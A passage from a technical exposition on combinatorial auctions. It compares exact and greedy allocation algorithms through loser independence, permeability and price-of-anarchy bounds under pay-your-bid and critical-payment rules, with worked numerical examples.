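The bad bids are no longer an equilibrium if the exact algorithm is replaced with the greedy one that scores each bid by $b_i/\sqrt{|S_i|}$. With 100 items, a whole-set bid of 1 scores 0.1, so a single-item bidder can go to the top of the list by bidding 0.11. The bad bids are an equilibrium again if the single items are worth only 0.1 each and ties go to the whole-set bidders, but then the optimal welfare is 10 and the equilibrium welfare is 1. The loss in this example is therefore a factor of 10, which is the greedy algorithm's approximation ratio $\sqrt{m}$, whereas the exact algorithm could lose a factor of 100.

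### Loser independence

The two algorithms react differently when losers change their bids. Chekuri and Gamzu defined the first property of this kind while working on a different problem, in which each bidder wants an object of known size packed into one of several bins. They filled the bins one at a time with a single-bin algorithm and needed the whole procedure to be monotone, but found that a monotone single-bin algorithm does not guarantee this.

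Their counterexample uses an algorithm that makes two greedy packings of a bin, one in order of bid and one in order of bid per unit of size, and keeps the more valuable one. Take two bins of size 1 and these bidders:

| Size of object | Number of bidders | Bid of each |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2 | 1.1 |
| 3/4 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1/4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.9 |

The algorithm puts the two objects of size 1/2 in the first bin, for a total of 2.2, and the objects of size 3/4 and 1/4 in the second, for a total of 2. If the owner of the smallest object raises its bid to 0.6, that object moves to the top of the list by bid per unit of size and leaves room in the first bin for only one object of size 1/2. That packing is worth 1.7, so the algorithm instead fills the bin with a single object of size 1, worth 1.9. The same thing happens in the second bin, so the bidder loses its place by raising its bid.

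This happens because the bidder changes who wins in the first bin even though it loses there with either bid. An algorithm is *loser-independent* if a bidder cannot change who wins while still losing. In Chekuri and Gamzu's definition, when a loser improves its bid, the algorithm either selects that bidder or returns the same outcome as before. Lucier and Borodin's definition covers any change of bid that leaves the bidder losing.

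Exact algorithms are loser-independent as long as they break ties consistently. If bidder $i$ loses both before and after changing its bid, the algorithm both times chooses the best set among those without $i$, and the totals of those sets do not depend on $i$'s bid. In Hartline's example, the danger in using the exact algorithm came from many losers who could have won together, not from a lack of loser independence.

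Lucier and Borodin's stronger property covers simultaneous bid changes. In a single-parameter setting, an algorithm $f$ is *strongly loser-independent* if, whenever $f(b) \neq f(b')$, at least one bidder $i$ with $b_i \neq b'_i$ either wins under $b$ or would win by switching to $b'_i$ alone. Equivalently, any number of losers can change their bids at once without changing the outcome, as long as each stays below its original critical bid. Hartline and colleagues later called essentially the same property *coalitional non-bossiness*.

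Lucier and Borodin separate the two properties with an auction of two items, $a$ and $b$. Bidder 1 bids 10 for both items, bidder 2 bids 3 for $a$, and bidder 3 bids 3 for $b$. The exact algorithm selects bidder 1, since 10 is more than 6. If only one of bidders 2 and 3 raises its bid to 6, their bids total 9 and bidder 1 still wins. If both raise their bids to 6, the total is 12 and they win. Each bid is still below its bidder's original critical bid of 7, so the exact algorithm is not strongly loser-independent.

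The square-root greedy algorithm gives bidder 1 a score of $10/\sqrt2 \approx 7.07$ on the same bids. A small bidder's score is its bid, so a small bidder who bids 6 loses whether or not the other small bidder also bids 6.

The critical bids explain the difference. Under the exact algorithm, bidder 2's critical bid is 10 minus bidder 3's bid, so it falls from 7 to 4 when bidder 3, who also loses, raises its bid from 3 to 6. Under the greedy algorithm, bidder 2's critical bid is 7.07 in both cases, because it depends only on the winner's bid.

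### Why greedy algorithms have the stronger property

A bid that a greedy algorithm rejects uses up no items, so it doesn't affect which bids the algorithm accepts further down the list. Moving the rejected bid changes nothing unless it moves up far enough to win.

Lucier and Borodin's proof also covers *adaptive* greedy algorithms, which may rescore the remaining bids after each acceptance based on who has been accepted so far. A *non-adaptive* algorithm uses one scoring rule throughout. The proof compares a run of the algorithm on bids $b$ with a run on bids $b'$, where only losers under $b$ have changed their bids, and supposes that the outcomes differ.

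Let $k$ be the first step at which the two runs accept different bidders, say $\ell$ in the run on $b$ and $j$ in the run on $b'$. Both runs accept the same bidders before step $k$, so at step $k$ they use the same scoring rule and choose from the same remaining bidders. Bidder $\ell$ wins under $b$, so its bid is the same in both runs. Since $j$ scores below $\ell$ in the first run and above it in the second, $j$ must have changed its bid.

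Let $j$ make its change alone. In the first $k-1$ steps, the algorithm accepts the same bidders as before, because they beat $j$'s new bid in the run on $b'$ and their own bids have not changed. At step $k$, $j$ beats $\ell$, who beat everyone else in the run on $b$, so $j$ wins. Therefore, if a group of losing bidders alters the outcome by changing their bids, at least one of them would have won by changing its bid alone, which is the definition of strong loser independence.

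Some common ways of combining greedy algorithms do not preserve the property. Designers often run a greedy algorithm that favours small bundles, compare its result with selling everything to the highest bidder, and keep the better of the two. Lucier and Borodin show that this combination can have a ratio of order $\sqrt m$ and a price of anarchy of order $m$. Their bad equilibrium resembles Hartline's in that everyone bids for the whole set, and no bidder can cause the items to be sold separately by changing only their own bid.

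### From critical bids to accepted bids

Strong loser independence matters because it allows the approximation guarantee to be applied to bids that nobody has made. Let $f$ be strongly loser-independent with ratio $\alpha$. Lucier and Borodin's key lemma is that for all bids $b$ and every feasible set $S$,

$$\sum_{i \in S} \tau_i \ \le\ \alpha \sum_{i \in f(b)} b_i .$$

To prove it, pick a small $\varepsilon > 0$ and raise the bid of every loser in $S$ to $\tau_i - \varepsilon$, leaving it alone if it is already higher. Call the new bids $b'$. Every changed bid is still below its critical bid, so the algorithm selects the same winners, and their bids are the same as before. The approximation guarantee holds for every bid vector, including this hypothetical one, so

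$$\sum_{i \in f(b)} b_i \;=\; \sum_{i \in f(b')} b'_i \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\alpha} \sum_{i \in S} b'_i \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\alpha} \sum_{i \in S} (\tau_i - \varepsilon).$$

The last step uses the fact that a winner's bid is never below its critical bid. Letting $\varepsilon$ shrink to zero gives the lemma.

The argument fails at the equals sign for the exact algorithm, because raising the losers' bids together can change the winners. The table shows both algorithms on bids of 10, 3 and 3, where $S$ consists of the two small bidders.

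| | Exact algorithm | Square-root greedy |
|---|---|---|
| Approximation ratio $\alpha$ | 1 | 1.41 |
| Sum of accepted bids | 10 | 10 |
| Critical bid of each small bidder | 7 | 7.07 |
| Sum of these critical bids | 14 | 14.14 |
| $\alpha$ times accepted bids | 10 | 14.14 |

The critical bids are almost the same under both algorithms. The greedy algorithm satisfies the inequality with equality, but the exact algorithm violates it because its much better approximation ratio makes the inequality stricter. If the small bidders bid zero instead of 3, the exact algorithm's critical bids rise to 10 each, while the greedy algorithm's don't change.

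Neither ingredient is enough alone. An algorithm that always selects the same bidder, whatever the bids, is strongly loser-independent for trivial reasons, but it has no finite approximation ratio. (The smallest factor that makes the inequality true for an algorithm, however it comes about, is the algorithm's permeability, the subject of the next section.)

### What follows when winners pay their bids

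Under the pay-your-bid rule, the sum of the accepted bids is the revenue, so the lemma supplies exactly the inequality that was missing. Take pure Nash equilibria first. Let $b$ be an equilibrium and $S$ an optimal set. Each bidder in $S$ could win by bidding just above its critical bid, so its equilibrium utility is at least $v_i - \tau_i$. Adding these inequalities up gives

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{OPT}(v) &\le \sum_i u_i(b) + \sum_{i \in S} \tau_i \\
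&\le \sum_i u_i(b) + \alpha\,\text{Rev}(b) \\
&= W(b) + (\alpha - 1)\,\text{Rev}(b) \ \le\ \alpha\, W(b).
\end{aligned}$$

The price of anarchy over pure Nash equilibria is therefore at most $\alpha$, so strategic behaviour does not increase the approximation's worst-case loss. The earlier example with single items worth 0.1 shows that the square-root greedy algorithm can lose this much.

Lucier and Borodin prove the theorem for a more general setting, in which a bidder may bid different amounts on several bundles and win any one of them. Because a winner may have losing bids on other bundles, they define strong loser independence in terms of losing bids. They also have to rule out a subtler kind of overbidding, where a bidder exaggerates its bid on one bundle to improve its chances of winning another. They show that this never helps if the algorithm is monotone and strongly loser-independent.

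In this general setting, a pure equilibrium may not exist. In one of their examples, a greedy algorithm sells items $a$ and $b$ in order of bid, and each bidder can win at most one item. Bidder 1 values $a$ at 4 and $b$ at 2, bidder 2 values only $a$, at 3, and bidder 3 values only $b$, at 3. In equilibrium, bidder 3 would have to win $b$, since it can profitably outbid anything bidder 1 would pay. Bidder 1 would then have to win $a$, bidding at least 3 to keep bidder 2 out, which leaves it a utility of at most 1. But if bidder 1 bids only on $a$, bidder 3 has no competition and cuts its bid to almost nothing. Bidder 1 would then rather take $b$ for almost nothing and earn close to 2. So this auction has no pure equilibrium, even if all bids must be multiples of some small amount.

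Mixed and Bayes–Nash equilibria are therefore the more important case. For these, the random bid from the smoothness proof earns at least $\beta(1 - e^{-1/\beta})v_i - \beta\tau_i$ for any chosen $\beta > 0$. Summing over the optimal set and applying the lemma makes the mechanism smooth with $\lambda = \beta(1 - e^{-1/\beta})$ and $\mu = \alpha\beta$. With $\beta = 1/\alpha$, $\mu$ is 1 and

$$\text{PoA} \ \le\ \frac{\alpha}{1 - e^{-\alpha}}.$$

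The choice of $\beta$ makes a large difference to the bound. Syrgkanis gives a short proof of a $2\alpha$ bound, in which each bidder deviates to bidding half its value, and notes that the random bid with $\beta = 1$ improves the bound to $\alpha e/(e-1)$.

| Ratio $\alpha$ | Bid half the value | Random bid, $\beta = 1$ | Random bid, $\beta = 1/\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.16 | 2.31 |
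| 3 | 6 | 4.75 | 3.16 |
| 10 | 20 | 15.82 | 10.0005 |

With $\alpha = 10$ and $\beta = 1/10$, the deviating bidder bids about 90% of its value on average. It earns little when it wins, but its guaranteed utility falls only slowly as its critical bid rises. This tradeoff is better when the critical bids can total ten times the revenue.

Lucier and Borodin reach the same bound from the equilibrium side, without choosing a deviation in advance. Suppose that a bidder with value $v$ has an expected utility of $u$ in equilibrium. A bid of $z$ would earn $v - z$ with probability $\Pr[\tau \le z]$, and this cannot be more than $u$. So $\Pr[\tau \le z] \le u/(v - z)$, which means that a bidder who earns little must be facing high critical bids. Integrating over $z$ gives

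$$\mathbf{E}[\tau] \ \ge\ v - u\left(1 + \ln\frac{v}{u}\right).$$

For example, a bidder with a value of 10 and an expected utility of 2 must face an average critical bid of at least 4.78. The lemma then relates these critical bids to revenue.

The first version of Lucier and Borodin's paper had a bound of $\alpha + O(\log \alpha)$. Lucier improved this to $\alpha + O(\alpha^2/e^\alpha)$, which still appears in the paper's introduction. Syrgkanis and Tardos independently reached $\alpha + O(\alpha/e^\alpha)$, and the current proof matches their bound. The bound also covers coarse correlated equilibria. In every case, the price of anarchy is at most about 0.58 above the approximation ratio.

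Some loss beyond $\alpha$ is unavoidable. For every $\alpha \ge 2$, Lucier and Borodin construct an auction that uses a greedy algorithm with approximation ratio $\alpha$ and has a mixed equilibrium that loses more than a factor of $\alpha$. One bidder values a large bundle at $k$ and can get a different item, worth 1, for free. Its rivals randomise their bids so that a bid of $k - z$ on the bundle wins with probability at most $1/z$. Bidding on the bundle therefore earns at most 1 on average, so the bidder takes the small item.

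The extra loss from this is tiny because it grows only like $\ln k$, while total welfare grows like $k^2$, and it appears only when $\ln k$ exceeds roughly $\alpha$. The construction shows that the price of anarchy can be at least $\alpha + \alpha^2/e^{4\alpha}$. For $\alpha = 2$ this is about 2.001, while the upper bound is 2.31, so the construction rules out a general bound of $\alpha$ but leaves most of the gap open. For large $\alpha$ the gap is negligible, since both bounds approach $\alpha$ exponentially fast.

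With these theorems, existing greedy algorithms can serve as auctions without new design work. If no bundle has more than $k$ items, greedy by bid has a ratio of $k$ for single-minded bidders and $k + 1$ for bidders who would accept any of several bundles. Lucier and Borodin also list an adaptive greedy algorithm for routing traffic through a network with limited capacity, and greedy by bid for scheduling unit-length jobs on several machines, which has a ratio of 3. An exact algorithm for the scheduling problem exists when bidders are single-minded, but its running time grows as the seventh power of the number of jobs, while the greedy algorithm's grows linearly.

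### What changes with critical payments

If winners pay their critical bids, the revenue can be far below the sum of the accepted bids, so the lemma no longer bounds critical bids by revenue. The no-overbidding assumption fills the gap, because it keeps the accepted bids below the winners' values. Each bidder in the optimal set $S$ could bid its true value and earn at least $v_i - \tau_i$. In a pure equilibrium, therefore,

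$$\text{OPT}(v) \ \le\ \sum_i u_i(b) + \sum_{i \in S}\tau_i \ \le\ W(b) + \alpha \sum_{i \in f(b)} b_i \ \le\ (\alpha + 1)\,W(b).$$

A bidder can bid their true value without knowing the critical bid, so the same argument works on average. Lucier and Borodin therefore obtain a bound of $\alpha + 1$ for Bayes–Nash equilibria with independent values and for coarse correlated equilibria. When $\alpha$ is large, this bound is almost 1 larger than the bound for the pay-your-bid rule.

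The added 1 is nearly necessary. In their example, bidder 1 values items $a$ and $b$ at 1 each but can have only one, and bidder 2 values only $a$, at 10. The greedy algorithm multiplies bidder 1's bid on $b$ by 10 and divides bidder 2's bid on $a$ by 10 before ranking them, which gives it an approximation ratio of 10.1. Suppose bidder 1 bids 1 on $a$ and nothing on $b$, while bidder 2 bids nothing. Bidder 1 wins $a$ for free and cannot do better. Bidder 2 would have to pay 10 for $a$, its full value to them. Welfare is 1, but giving $b$ to bidder 1 and $a$ to bidder 2 would yield 11.

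Single-minded bidders never gain by overbidding, but a bidder with several acceptable bundles can sometimes gain. Lucier and Borodin show this with a greedy auction in which each bidder can win one item. Bidder 1 values $b$ at 2 and $c$ at 4. Bidder 2 bids 3 for $c$. Bidder 3 bids 6 for $b$ with probability one half and otherwise does not bid for it.

Without overbidding, bidder 1 can earn at most 1 on average, for instance by winning $c$ at a price of 3. If it bids 5 for $b$ and 4 for $c$, it wins $b$ for free whenever bidder 3 stays away and wins $c$ otherwise, earning 1.5 on average. The inflated bid lets bidder 1 get $b$ when it is cheap and $c$ otherwise, which honest bids cannot do.

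The remedy is to modify the mechanism so that it keeps only each bidder's highest bid, on a single bundle, and discards the rest. Overbidding is then a dominated strategy, and the bound of $\alpha + 1$ needs only the weaker assumption that bidders avoid dominated strategies.

### Correlated values

In a single-parameter setting, the pay-your-bid bound of $\alpha/(1 - e^{-\alpha})$ also holds when bidders' values are correlated. Lucier and Borodin prove a bound of $4\alpha$ for bidders who could win different bundles, under any joint distribution of values, but only for non-adaptive greedy algorithms.

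In this proof, the bidder deviates by bidding half of their true value on every bundle at once, which requires no guess about the other bidders. Let $y$ be the bidder's bundle in the optimal allocation. If the critical bid for $y$ is more than half its value to the bidder, the lemma bounds the loss in terms of the bids that the algorithm currently accepts. Otherwise the half-value bid on $y$ is high enough to win, so the bidder wins either $y$ or some bundle $x$ that the algorithm ranks above it. The bundle $x$ must be worth at least $1/\alpha$ times as much as $y$. If it were worth less, the algorithm would miss its guaranteed ratio on an input where only this bidder bids, and only on $x$ and $y$.

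This last step can fail for an adaptive algorithm, which may rank $x$ above $y$ only because of what it has already accepted. An input with a single bidder then gives no information about that ranking. The restriction excludes, for example, the adaptive routing algorithm. Lucier and Borodin leave open whether a bound of order $\alpha$ extends to adaptive greedy algorithms, or to all strongly loser-independent ones. The bound of $4\alpha$ also holds for critical payments when bidders do not overbid.

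### Matroid constraints

An algorithm can be both exact and strongly loser independent when the feasible sets form a *matroid*. This means that the sets are downward-closed and that, whenever one feasible set is larger than another, some member of the larger set can join the smaller one without making it infeasible. If a seller has $k$ identical units and each bidder wants one, the sets of at most $k$ bidders form a matroid. If each bidder instead wants any one item from a known list, the sets of bidders who can all receive an item from their lists at the same time also form a matroid.

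On a matroid, the greedy algorithm that accepts bids from highest to lowest gives the best possible total, so the lemma holds with $\alpha = 1$. Hartline and colleagues derive from this that the highest-bids-win auction on a matroid has a guarantee at least as good as that of a single-item first-price auction, so its price of anarchy is at most 1.58. In their interpretation, bidders in these settings displace one another one for one. The trouble in Hartline's example came from a bidder who displaced many others at once.

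That result allows each bidder only one bid. Lucier and Syrgkanis (2015), in *Greedy Algorithms make Efficient Mechanisms*, extend it to bidders who want several elements of a matroid and bid on each separately. Lucier and Borodin's theorem does not cover such auctions, because it requires bidders to bid on whole bundles. The price of anarchy is at most 3 if values are *fractionally subadditive*, meaning that a bidder's value for a set is the highest of several additive valuations. This class includes all valuations with diminishing returns.

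In the proof, each bidder deviates by bidding two-thirds of its value on every element it could win. If the deviation fails, the proof has to charge the loss to somebody's payment without charging any one payment too often. Lucier and Syrgkanis do this with an exchange property of matroids, because several bidders may face the same critical price and would all charge the bid that sets it. The property gives each bidder a separate group of current winners that the bidder's share of the optimal set could replace. Each payment is then charged at most once for these replacements and once more for the deviating bidder's own earlier wins. The deviation leaves a third of the value as profit, and the mechanism is $(1/3, 1)$-smooth.

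The constant is not tight. Syrgkanis had already proved a bound of 1.58 for a special case, separate first-price auctions of several items. Lucier and Syrgkanis use a single argument that gives slightly worse constants but covers many auctions, including some for advertising slots on search pages.

The charging becomes harder beyond matroids. Suppose the elements are possible pairs between two groups, and no member of either group can be in more than one accepted pair. This constraint is the intersection of two matroids, and greedy by bid is no longer exact. Lucier and Syrgkanis prove a bound of 8 for bidders with additive values. For the intersection of $k$ matroids, they conjecture that greedy by bid has a price of anarchy of order $k$, but they prove this only for the exact algorithm. In Hartline's example, each of the $m$ items imposes its own matroid constraint, since at most one winner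 can have it. The exact algorithm loses a factor of $m$ there, which is consistent with their result.

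## Which single number decides what smoothness can prove?

The proofs of the bounds for greedy auctions use strong loser independence and the approximation ratio only once, to show that critical bids add up to at most $\alpha$ times the accepted bids. The rest of each proof needs only that inequality, which an algorithm might satisfy with a different factor and for a different reason. Dütting and Kesselheim use this idea to assign a number to each allocation algorithm in a single-parameter setting. The number gives a bound on the price of anarchy and limits how good a bound any smoothness proof can give.

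### Permeability

Let $f$ be a monotone, deterministic algorithm. Its *permeability* is the smallest $\gamma \ge 1$ such that, for all bids $b$ and every feasible set $S$,

$$\sum_{i \in S} \tau_i(b_{-i}) \ \le\ \gamma \sum_{i \in f(b)} b_i .$$

The left side adds up the bids that the members of $S$ would each need to win if everyone else's bids stayed the same. The right side is $\gamma$ times the total of the current winners' bids, which is the seller's revenue under the pay-your-bid rule. The definition doesn't involve values, probability distributions or equilibria, so $\gamma$ depends only on the algorithm and the feasible sets.

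For a single item that goes to the highest bidder, $\gamma = 1$, because a feasible set contains at most one bidder and no bidder's critical bid exceeds the highest bid, which is also the revenue.

A larger example is the earlier auction of 100 items, now with only one whole-set bidder. That bidder bids 1, and the 100 single-item bidders, who can all win together, bid zero, so the accepted bids total 1. The single-item bidders' critical bids are 1 each under the exact algorithm, for a total of 100, and 0.1 each under the square-root greedy algorithm, for a total of 10.

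These bids are a worst case for both algorithms. Under the exact algorithm, a bidder who offers more than the total of the accepted bids is certain to win, because serving that bidder alone beats every set without it. Each critical bid is therefore at most that total, and at most 100 bidders can win together, so $\gamma = 100$. For the square-root greedy algorithm, Lucier and Borodin's lemma with $\alpha = 10$ shows that $\gamma$ is at most 10, so it is exactly 10. Hartline gives the general comparison, in which $\gamma$ is $m$ for the exact algorithm and $\sqrt m$ for the greedy one in the convention used here.

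Greedy selection does not help with every scoring rule. If the algorithm ranks bids by size, a single-item bidder again has to match the whole-set bid of 1, and $\gamma$ is 100. *Prophet Inequalities Made Easy* (Dütting, Feldman and colleagues, 2017) shows that exact optimisation never has lower permeability than this greedy-by-bid rule, for any family of problems that also contains the smaller problems left over once some winners are fixed. A newcomer must outbid the combined bids of the winners it displaces under the exact algorithm, but only the highest of those bids under greedy by bid.

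### From permeability to a welfare bound

The smoothness proof for strongly loser-independent algorithms needs only one change, which is to replace $\alpha$ with $\gamma$. With the same random bid, for any chosen $\beta > 0$, the pay-your-bid mechanism is smooth with $\lambda = \beta(1 - e^{-1/\beta})$ and $\mu = \gamma\beta$. Raising $\beta$ increases $\lambda$, which costs nothing as long as $\mu$ stays at or below 1. Once $\mu$ passes 1, the bound becomes $\gamma/(1 - e^{-1/\beta})$, which gets worse as $\beta$ grows. The best choice is therefore $\beta = 1/\gamma$, where $\mu$ is exactly 1, and

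$$\text{PoA} \ \le\ \frac{\gamma}{1 - e^{-\gamma}}.$$

The bound covers the same equilibria as before. In the auction with 100 items, it is 10.0005 for the square-root greedy algorithm and 100, to more than forty decimal places, for the exact algorithm.

### Why no smoothness proof can do much better

Suppose the pay-your-bid mechanism is $(\lambda, \mu)$-smooth for some choice of deviations. The smoothness inequality must then hold for every combination of values and bids, including adversarially chosen ones.

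Take any bids $b$ and any feasible set $S$. Give each bidder in $S$ a value equal to its critical bid, and give everyone else a value of zero. A bidder in $S$ cannot win with a bid below its value, and a winner pays its bid, so no deviation earns it anything. The others have nothing to gain either. The left side of the smoothness inequality is then at most zero, and the optimal welfare is the sum of the critical bids in $S$:

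$$0 \ \ge\ \lambda \sum_{i \in S} \tau_i(b_{-i}) \;-\; \mu \sum_{i \in f(b)} b_i .$$

The critical bids of $S$ therefore total at most $\mu/\lambda$ times the accepted bids. Since $b$ and $S$ were arbitrary, $\gamma \le \mu/\lambda$ whenever $\gamma$ is above 1. The price of anarchy bound from smoothness is $\max(1,\mu)/\lambda$, which is at least $\mu/\lambda$, so no smoothness proof can give a bound below $\gamma$. (When $\gamma = 1$ this is trivially true, because the price of anarchy is never below 1.)

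In this argument, each single-item bidder in the 100-item auction has a value of 1 and the whole-set bidder has a value of 0. Under the exact algorithm, smoothness then requires $100\lambda \le \mu$, so no deviation can lead to a bound better than 100.

The best bound that smoothness can prove thus lies between $\gamma$ and $\gamma/(1 - e^{-\gamma})$. These limits differ by $\gamma/(e^\gamma - 1)$, which is 0.58 for $\gamma = 1$, 0.16 for $\gamma = 3$ and less than 0.0005 for $\gamma = 10$.

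Dütting and Kesselheim describe their characterisation as tight, with matching upper and lower bounds. The remaining difference can be closed for algorithms that select the same winners when every bid is multiplied by the same number. All the exact and greedy algorithms discussed so far have this property. The argument works by making the deviating bidders uncertain about how high the current bids are.

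Start from bids $b$ and a set $S$ for which the critical bids are $\gamma$ times the accepted bids, and keep the values from the last argument. Now multiply all the bids in $b$ by a random factor $t$. Let $c = e^{-\gamma}$, let $t$ range from 0 to $1 - c$, and let the probability that $t$ is at most $x$ be

$$\Pr[t \le x] = \frac{c}{1 - x}.$$

Bidder $i$'s critical bid is now $t v_i$. If the bidder deviates to a bid of $x v_i$, it wins only when $t \le x$, and its expected utility is at most

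$$(1 - x)v_i \cdot \frac{c}{1-x} = c\,v_i .$$

Every deviation earns at most this much, so no bid is a good answer to the uncertainty. The average of $t$ works out at $1 - c - \gamma c$. Write $V$ for the sum of the values, so that the accepted bids total $V/\gamma$ before the scaling. Averaging the smoothness inequality over $t$ gives

$$cV \ \ge\ \lambda V - \mu\,(1 - c - \gamma c)\,\frac{V}{\gamma}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \lambda \ \le\ \max(1,\mu)\,\frac{1 - e^{-\gamma}}{\gamma}.$$

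Rearranged, this shows that $\max(1,\mu)/\lambda$ is at least $\gamma/(1 - e^{-\gamma})$, which is exactly the upper bound.

The single-item auction has $\gamma = 1$. If the deviating bidder's value is 10 and its critical bid ranges from 0 to 6.32, with probability $3.68/(10 - z)$ of being at most $z$, then no deviation can earn more than 3.68 on average. The average critical bid is 2.64. These add up to 6.32, the total that the random bid guarantees against every critical bid, so no other deviation can guarantee more.

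This argument proves the exact match only when a deviating bidder cannot use their own current bid to work out $t$. This condition is met when the deviation ignores the current bid, and in cases like the auction with 100 items, where the deviating bidders all currently bid zero and learn nothing from it. Without the condition, the simpler lower bound of $\gamma$ still holds.

### A limit on proofs

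Permeability describes what smoothness can prove, but the true loss can be much smaller. The lower-bound argument used a whole-set bidder who bids 1 for items it values at zero. No such bidder would do this in equilibrium, but smoothness has to hold for these bids anyway.

Consider the pay-your-bid auction in which one bidder wants the whole set and 100 others each want a single item. The exact algorithm has permeability 100 here, so smoothness cannot give a bound below 100. Yet every pure Nash equilibrium of this auction is fully efficient.

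To see this, suppose first that the whole-set bidder wins. Its bid must equal the total of the single-item bids, or it would bid less. Any single-item bidder could then win by bidding slightly more, and would do so if it valued the item above its current bid. So the single-item bidders' values total no more than their bids, which total no more than the winner's value. If the single-item bidders win instead, the whole-set bidder must value the items at no more than their total bid, or it would outbid them. That total is at most the sum of their values. Any single-item bidder who had bid zero and lost could join the winners by bidding slightly above zero.

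With a second whole-set bidder, Hartline's bad equilibrium becomes possible, and the true loss there is a factor of 100. The permeability is 100 in both auctions, so a smoothness proof gives the same bound whether or not anyone has a reason to keep the whole-set bid high.

### A version of the theorem with an extra 1

Dütting and colleagues credit the definition of permeability and the lower bound to Dütting and Kesselheim, but state the result as $\gamma \le (\mu + 1)/\lambda$ instead of $\mu/\lambda$. The extra 1 appears because, in the proof, they set each bidder's value to the larger of its bid and its critical bid, so current winners value winning at exactly what they bid.

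Winners can then gain by deviating. If one item is for sale and the two bids are 10 and 4, the winner's value in this construction is 10, so the winner could cut its bid to just above 4 and earn almost 6. The proof bounds the winners' total earnings by their combined values, which equal the accepted bids. The left side of the smoothness inequality is therefore at most $\sum_{i \in f(b)} b_i$ instead of zero, and moving that term across gives $\mu + 1$. Setting the values of winners outside $S$ to zero, and of winners inside $S$ to their critical bids, removes the possible gains and therefore the extra 1.

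Both statements are correct, but the one without the extra 1 gives a tighter bound. For the single-item auction with $\lambda = 1 - 1/e$ and $\mu = 1$, it limits $\gamma$ to 1.58, while the other limits it to 3.16. The actual value is 1. The weaker constant did not matter in the paper, because its results for general single-parameter problems already lose a factor of order $\gamma^2$.

The expression $(\mu + 1)/\lambda$ also appears, for an unrelated reason, as the price of anarchy bound when $\mu$ multiplies welfare instead of revenue. Under this convention, Syrgkanis treats a greedy pay-your-bid mechanism with ratio $c$ as a game and shows that it is $(1/2, c-1)$-smooth, which gives a bound of $2c$. The 2020/21 lecture notes *Algorithmic Game Theory* use the revenue convention for greedy auctions in which bidders may accept any of several bundles. There the mechanism is $(1/2, \sqrt{2m})$-smooth,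 which gives a bound of $2\sqrt{2m}$. Both results use the same deviation, bidding half the value of the optimal bundle, and $\mu$ is 1 lower in the first only because revenue has already been counted once. Dütting and colleagues use the revenue convention in the permeability theorem, so this difference does not explain the extra 1 there.

### Critical payments

Permeability also determines what smoothness can prove when winners pay their critical bids and nobody overbids. The earlier argument from truthful deviations, with $\gamma$ in place of $\alpha$, shows that the mechanism is weakly $(1, 0, \gamma)$-smooth, so the price of anarchy is at most $\gamma + 1$.

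The same values as before limit the bounds that can be proved with other deviations. A bidder whose value equals its critical bid earns nothing by winning, since it would pay the critical bid. In the auction with 100 items, revenue is also zero at these bids, because the whole-set bidder has no competition. Weak smoothness then requires $\lambda\gamma \le \mu_2$, so the bound it gives, $(\mu_2 + \max(1, \mu_1))/\lambda$, is at least $\gamma + 1/\lambda$. $\lambda$ cannot be more than 1, because if all bids are zero and only one bidder has a positive value, no deviation can earn more than the optimum. So the best provable bound is exactly $\gamma + 1$, which is 11 for the square-root greedy algorithm and 101 for the exact one.

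### Approximation times loser independence

An algorithm can have high permeability because it approximates badly or because losers can change the outcome together. To separate the two causes, we can measure the factor by which the total of the accepted bids grows when every loser's bid rises to just below its critical bid. Let $\delta \ge 1$ be the smallest upper bound on this factor over all original bids. A strongly loser-independent algorithm has $\delta = 1$, because its winners and their bids do not change.

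Call the raised bids $b'$. Every bidder now bids at least its original critical bid, apart from an amount that can be made as small as we like. Ignoring that amount,

$$\sum_{i \in S} \tau_i \ \le\ \sum_{i \in S} b'_i \ \le\ \alpha \sum_{i \in f(b')} b'_i \ \le\ \alpha\delta \sum_{i \in f(b)} b_i .$$

The second step applies the approximation guarantee to the raised bids, and the third uses the definition of $\delta$. Hence $\gamma \le \alpha\delta$. Dütting and Kesselheim similarly say that the number they assign to an algorithm is usually the product of its approximation guarantee and the degree to which the mechanism is loser independent, and that it typically does not correspond one-to-one to the approximation guarantee.

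The table gives both factors for single-minded auctions of 100 items.

| Algorithm | Ratio $\alpha$ | Growth $\delta$ | Product $\alpha\delta$ | Permeability $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Greedy by bid | 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Greedy by $b_i/\sqrt{\lvert S_i\rvert}$ | 10 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Better of greedy on small bundles and the highest bid | 10 to 19 | 100 | at least 1,000 | 100 |

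The exact algorithm and greedy by bid have the same permeability for opposite reasons. When one bidder bids 1 for the whole set and all the single-item bids rise from zero to just below 1, the exact algorithm switches to the single-item bidders, and its accepted total jumps from 1 to almost 100. Greedy by bid still accepts the whole-set bid, so it misses almost 99% of the total now available.

The algorithm in the last row greedily accepts bids on bundles of at most ten items, from highest to lowest, then keeps either that result or the single highest bid, whichever is larger. This is a version of the combination that Lucier and Borodin warned about. Its ratio is at most 19, because an optimal set has room for at most nine bundles of more than ten items, and the greedy part loses at most a factor of 10 on the rest. But its permeability is 100, the same as the exact algorithm's, because the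 whole-set bid of 1 again gives each single-item bidder a critical bid of 1.

The product is far too pessimistic for this algorithm because the algorithm's two weaknesses appear on different bids. When the single-item bidders raise their bids, the algorithm switches to them and gets almost the best possible total, so it does not lose the factor of 10 or more that the approximation guarantee allows.

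Permeability can even be lower than the approximation ratio. Suppose two bidders can both be served, but the algorithm always serves the first and serves the second only if it bids more than the first. If both honestly bid 1, the algorithm serves only the first, for a value of 1 when 2 was possible, so $\alpha = 2$. But the first bidder's critical bid is zero, and the second's equals the first's bid, which the seller receives, so $\gamma = 1$. When winners pay their bids, the first bidder has no reason to bid anything, and the second can then win by bidding almost nothing. Both are then served, so the auction does better with strategic bidders than with honest ones.

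An algorithm with low permeability $\gamma$ cannot approximate the best feasible total very poorly, and its losers cannot change the accepted total much by raising their bids together. For any bids, a loser's bid is at most its critical bid, and the winners' bids add up to the accepted total. The best feasible total is therefore at most $\gamma + 1$ times the accepted total, so $\alpha \le \gamma + 1$. The same reasoning applied to the raised bids gives $\delta \le \gamma + 1$.

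### Competitive efficiency

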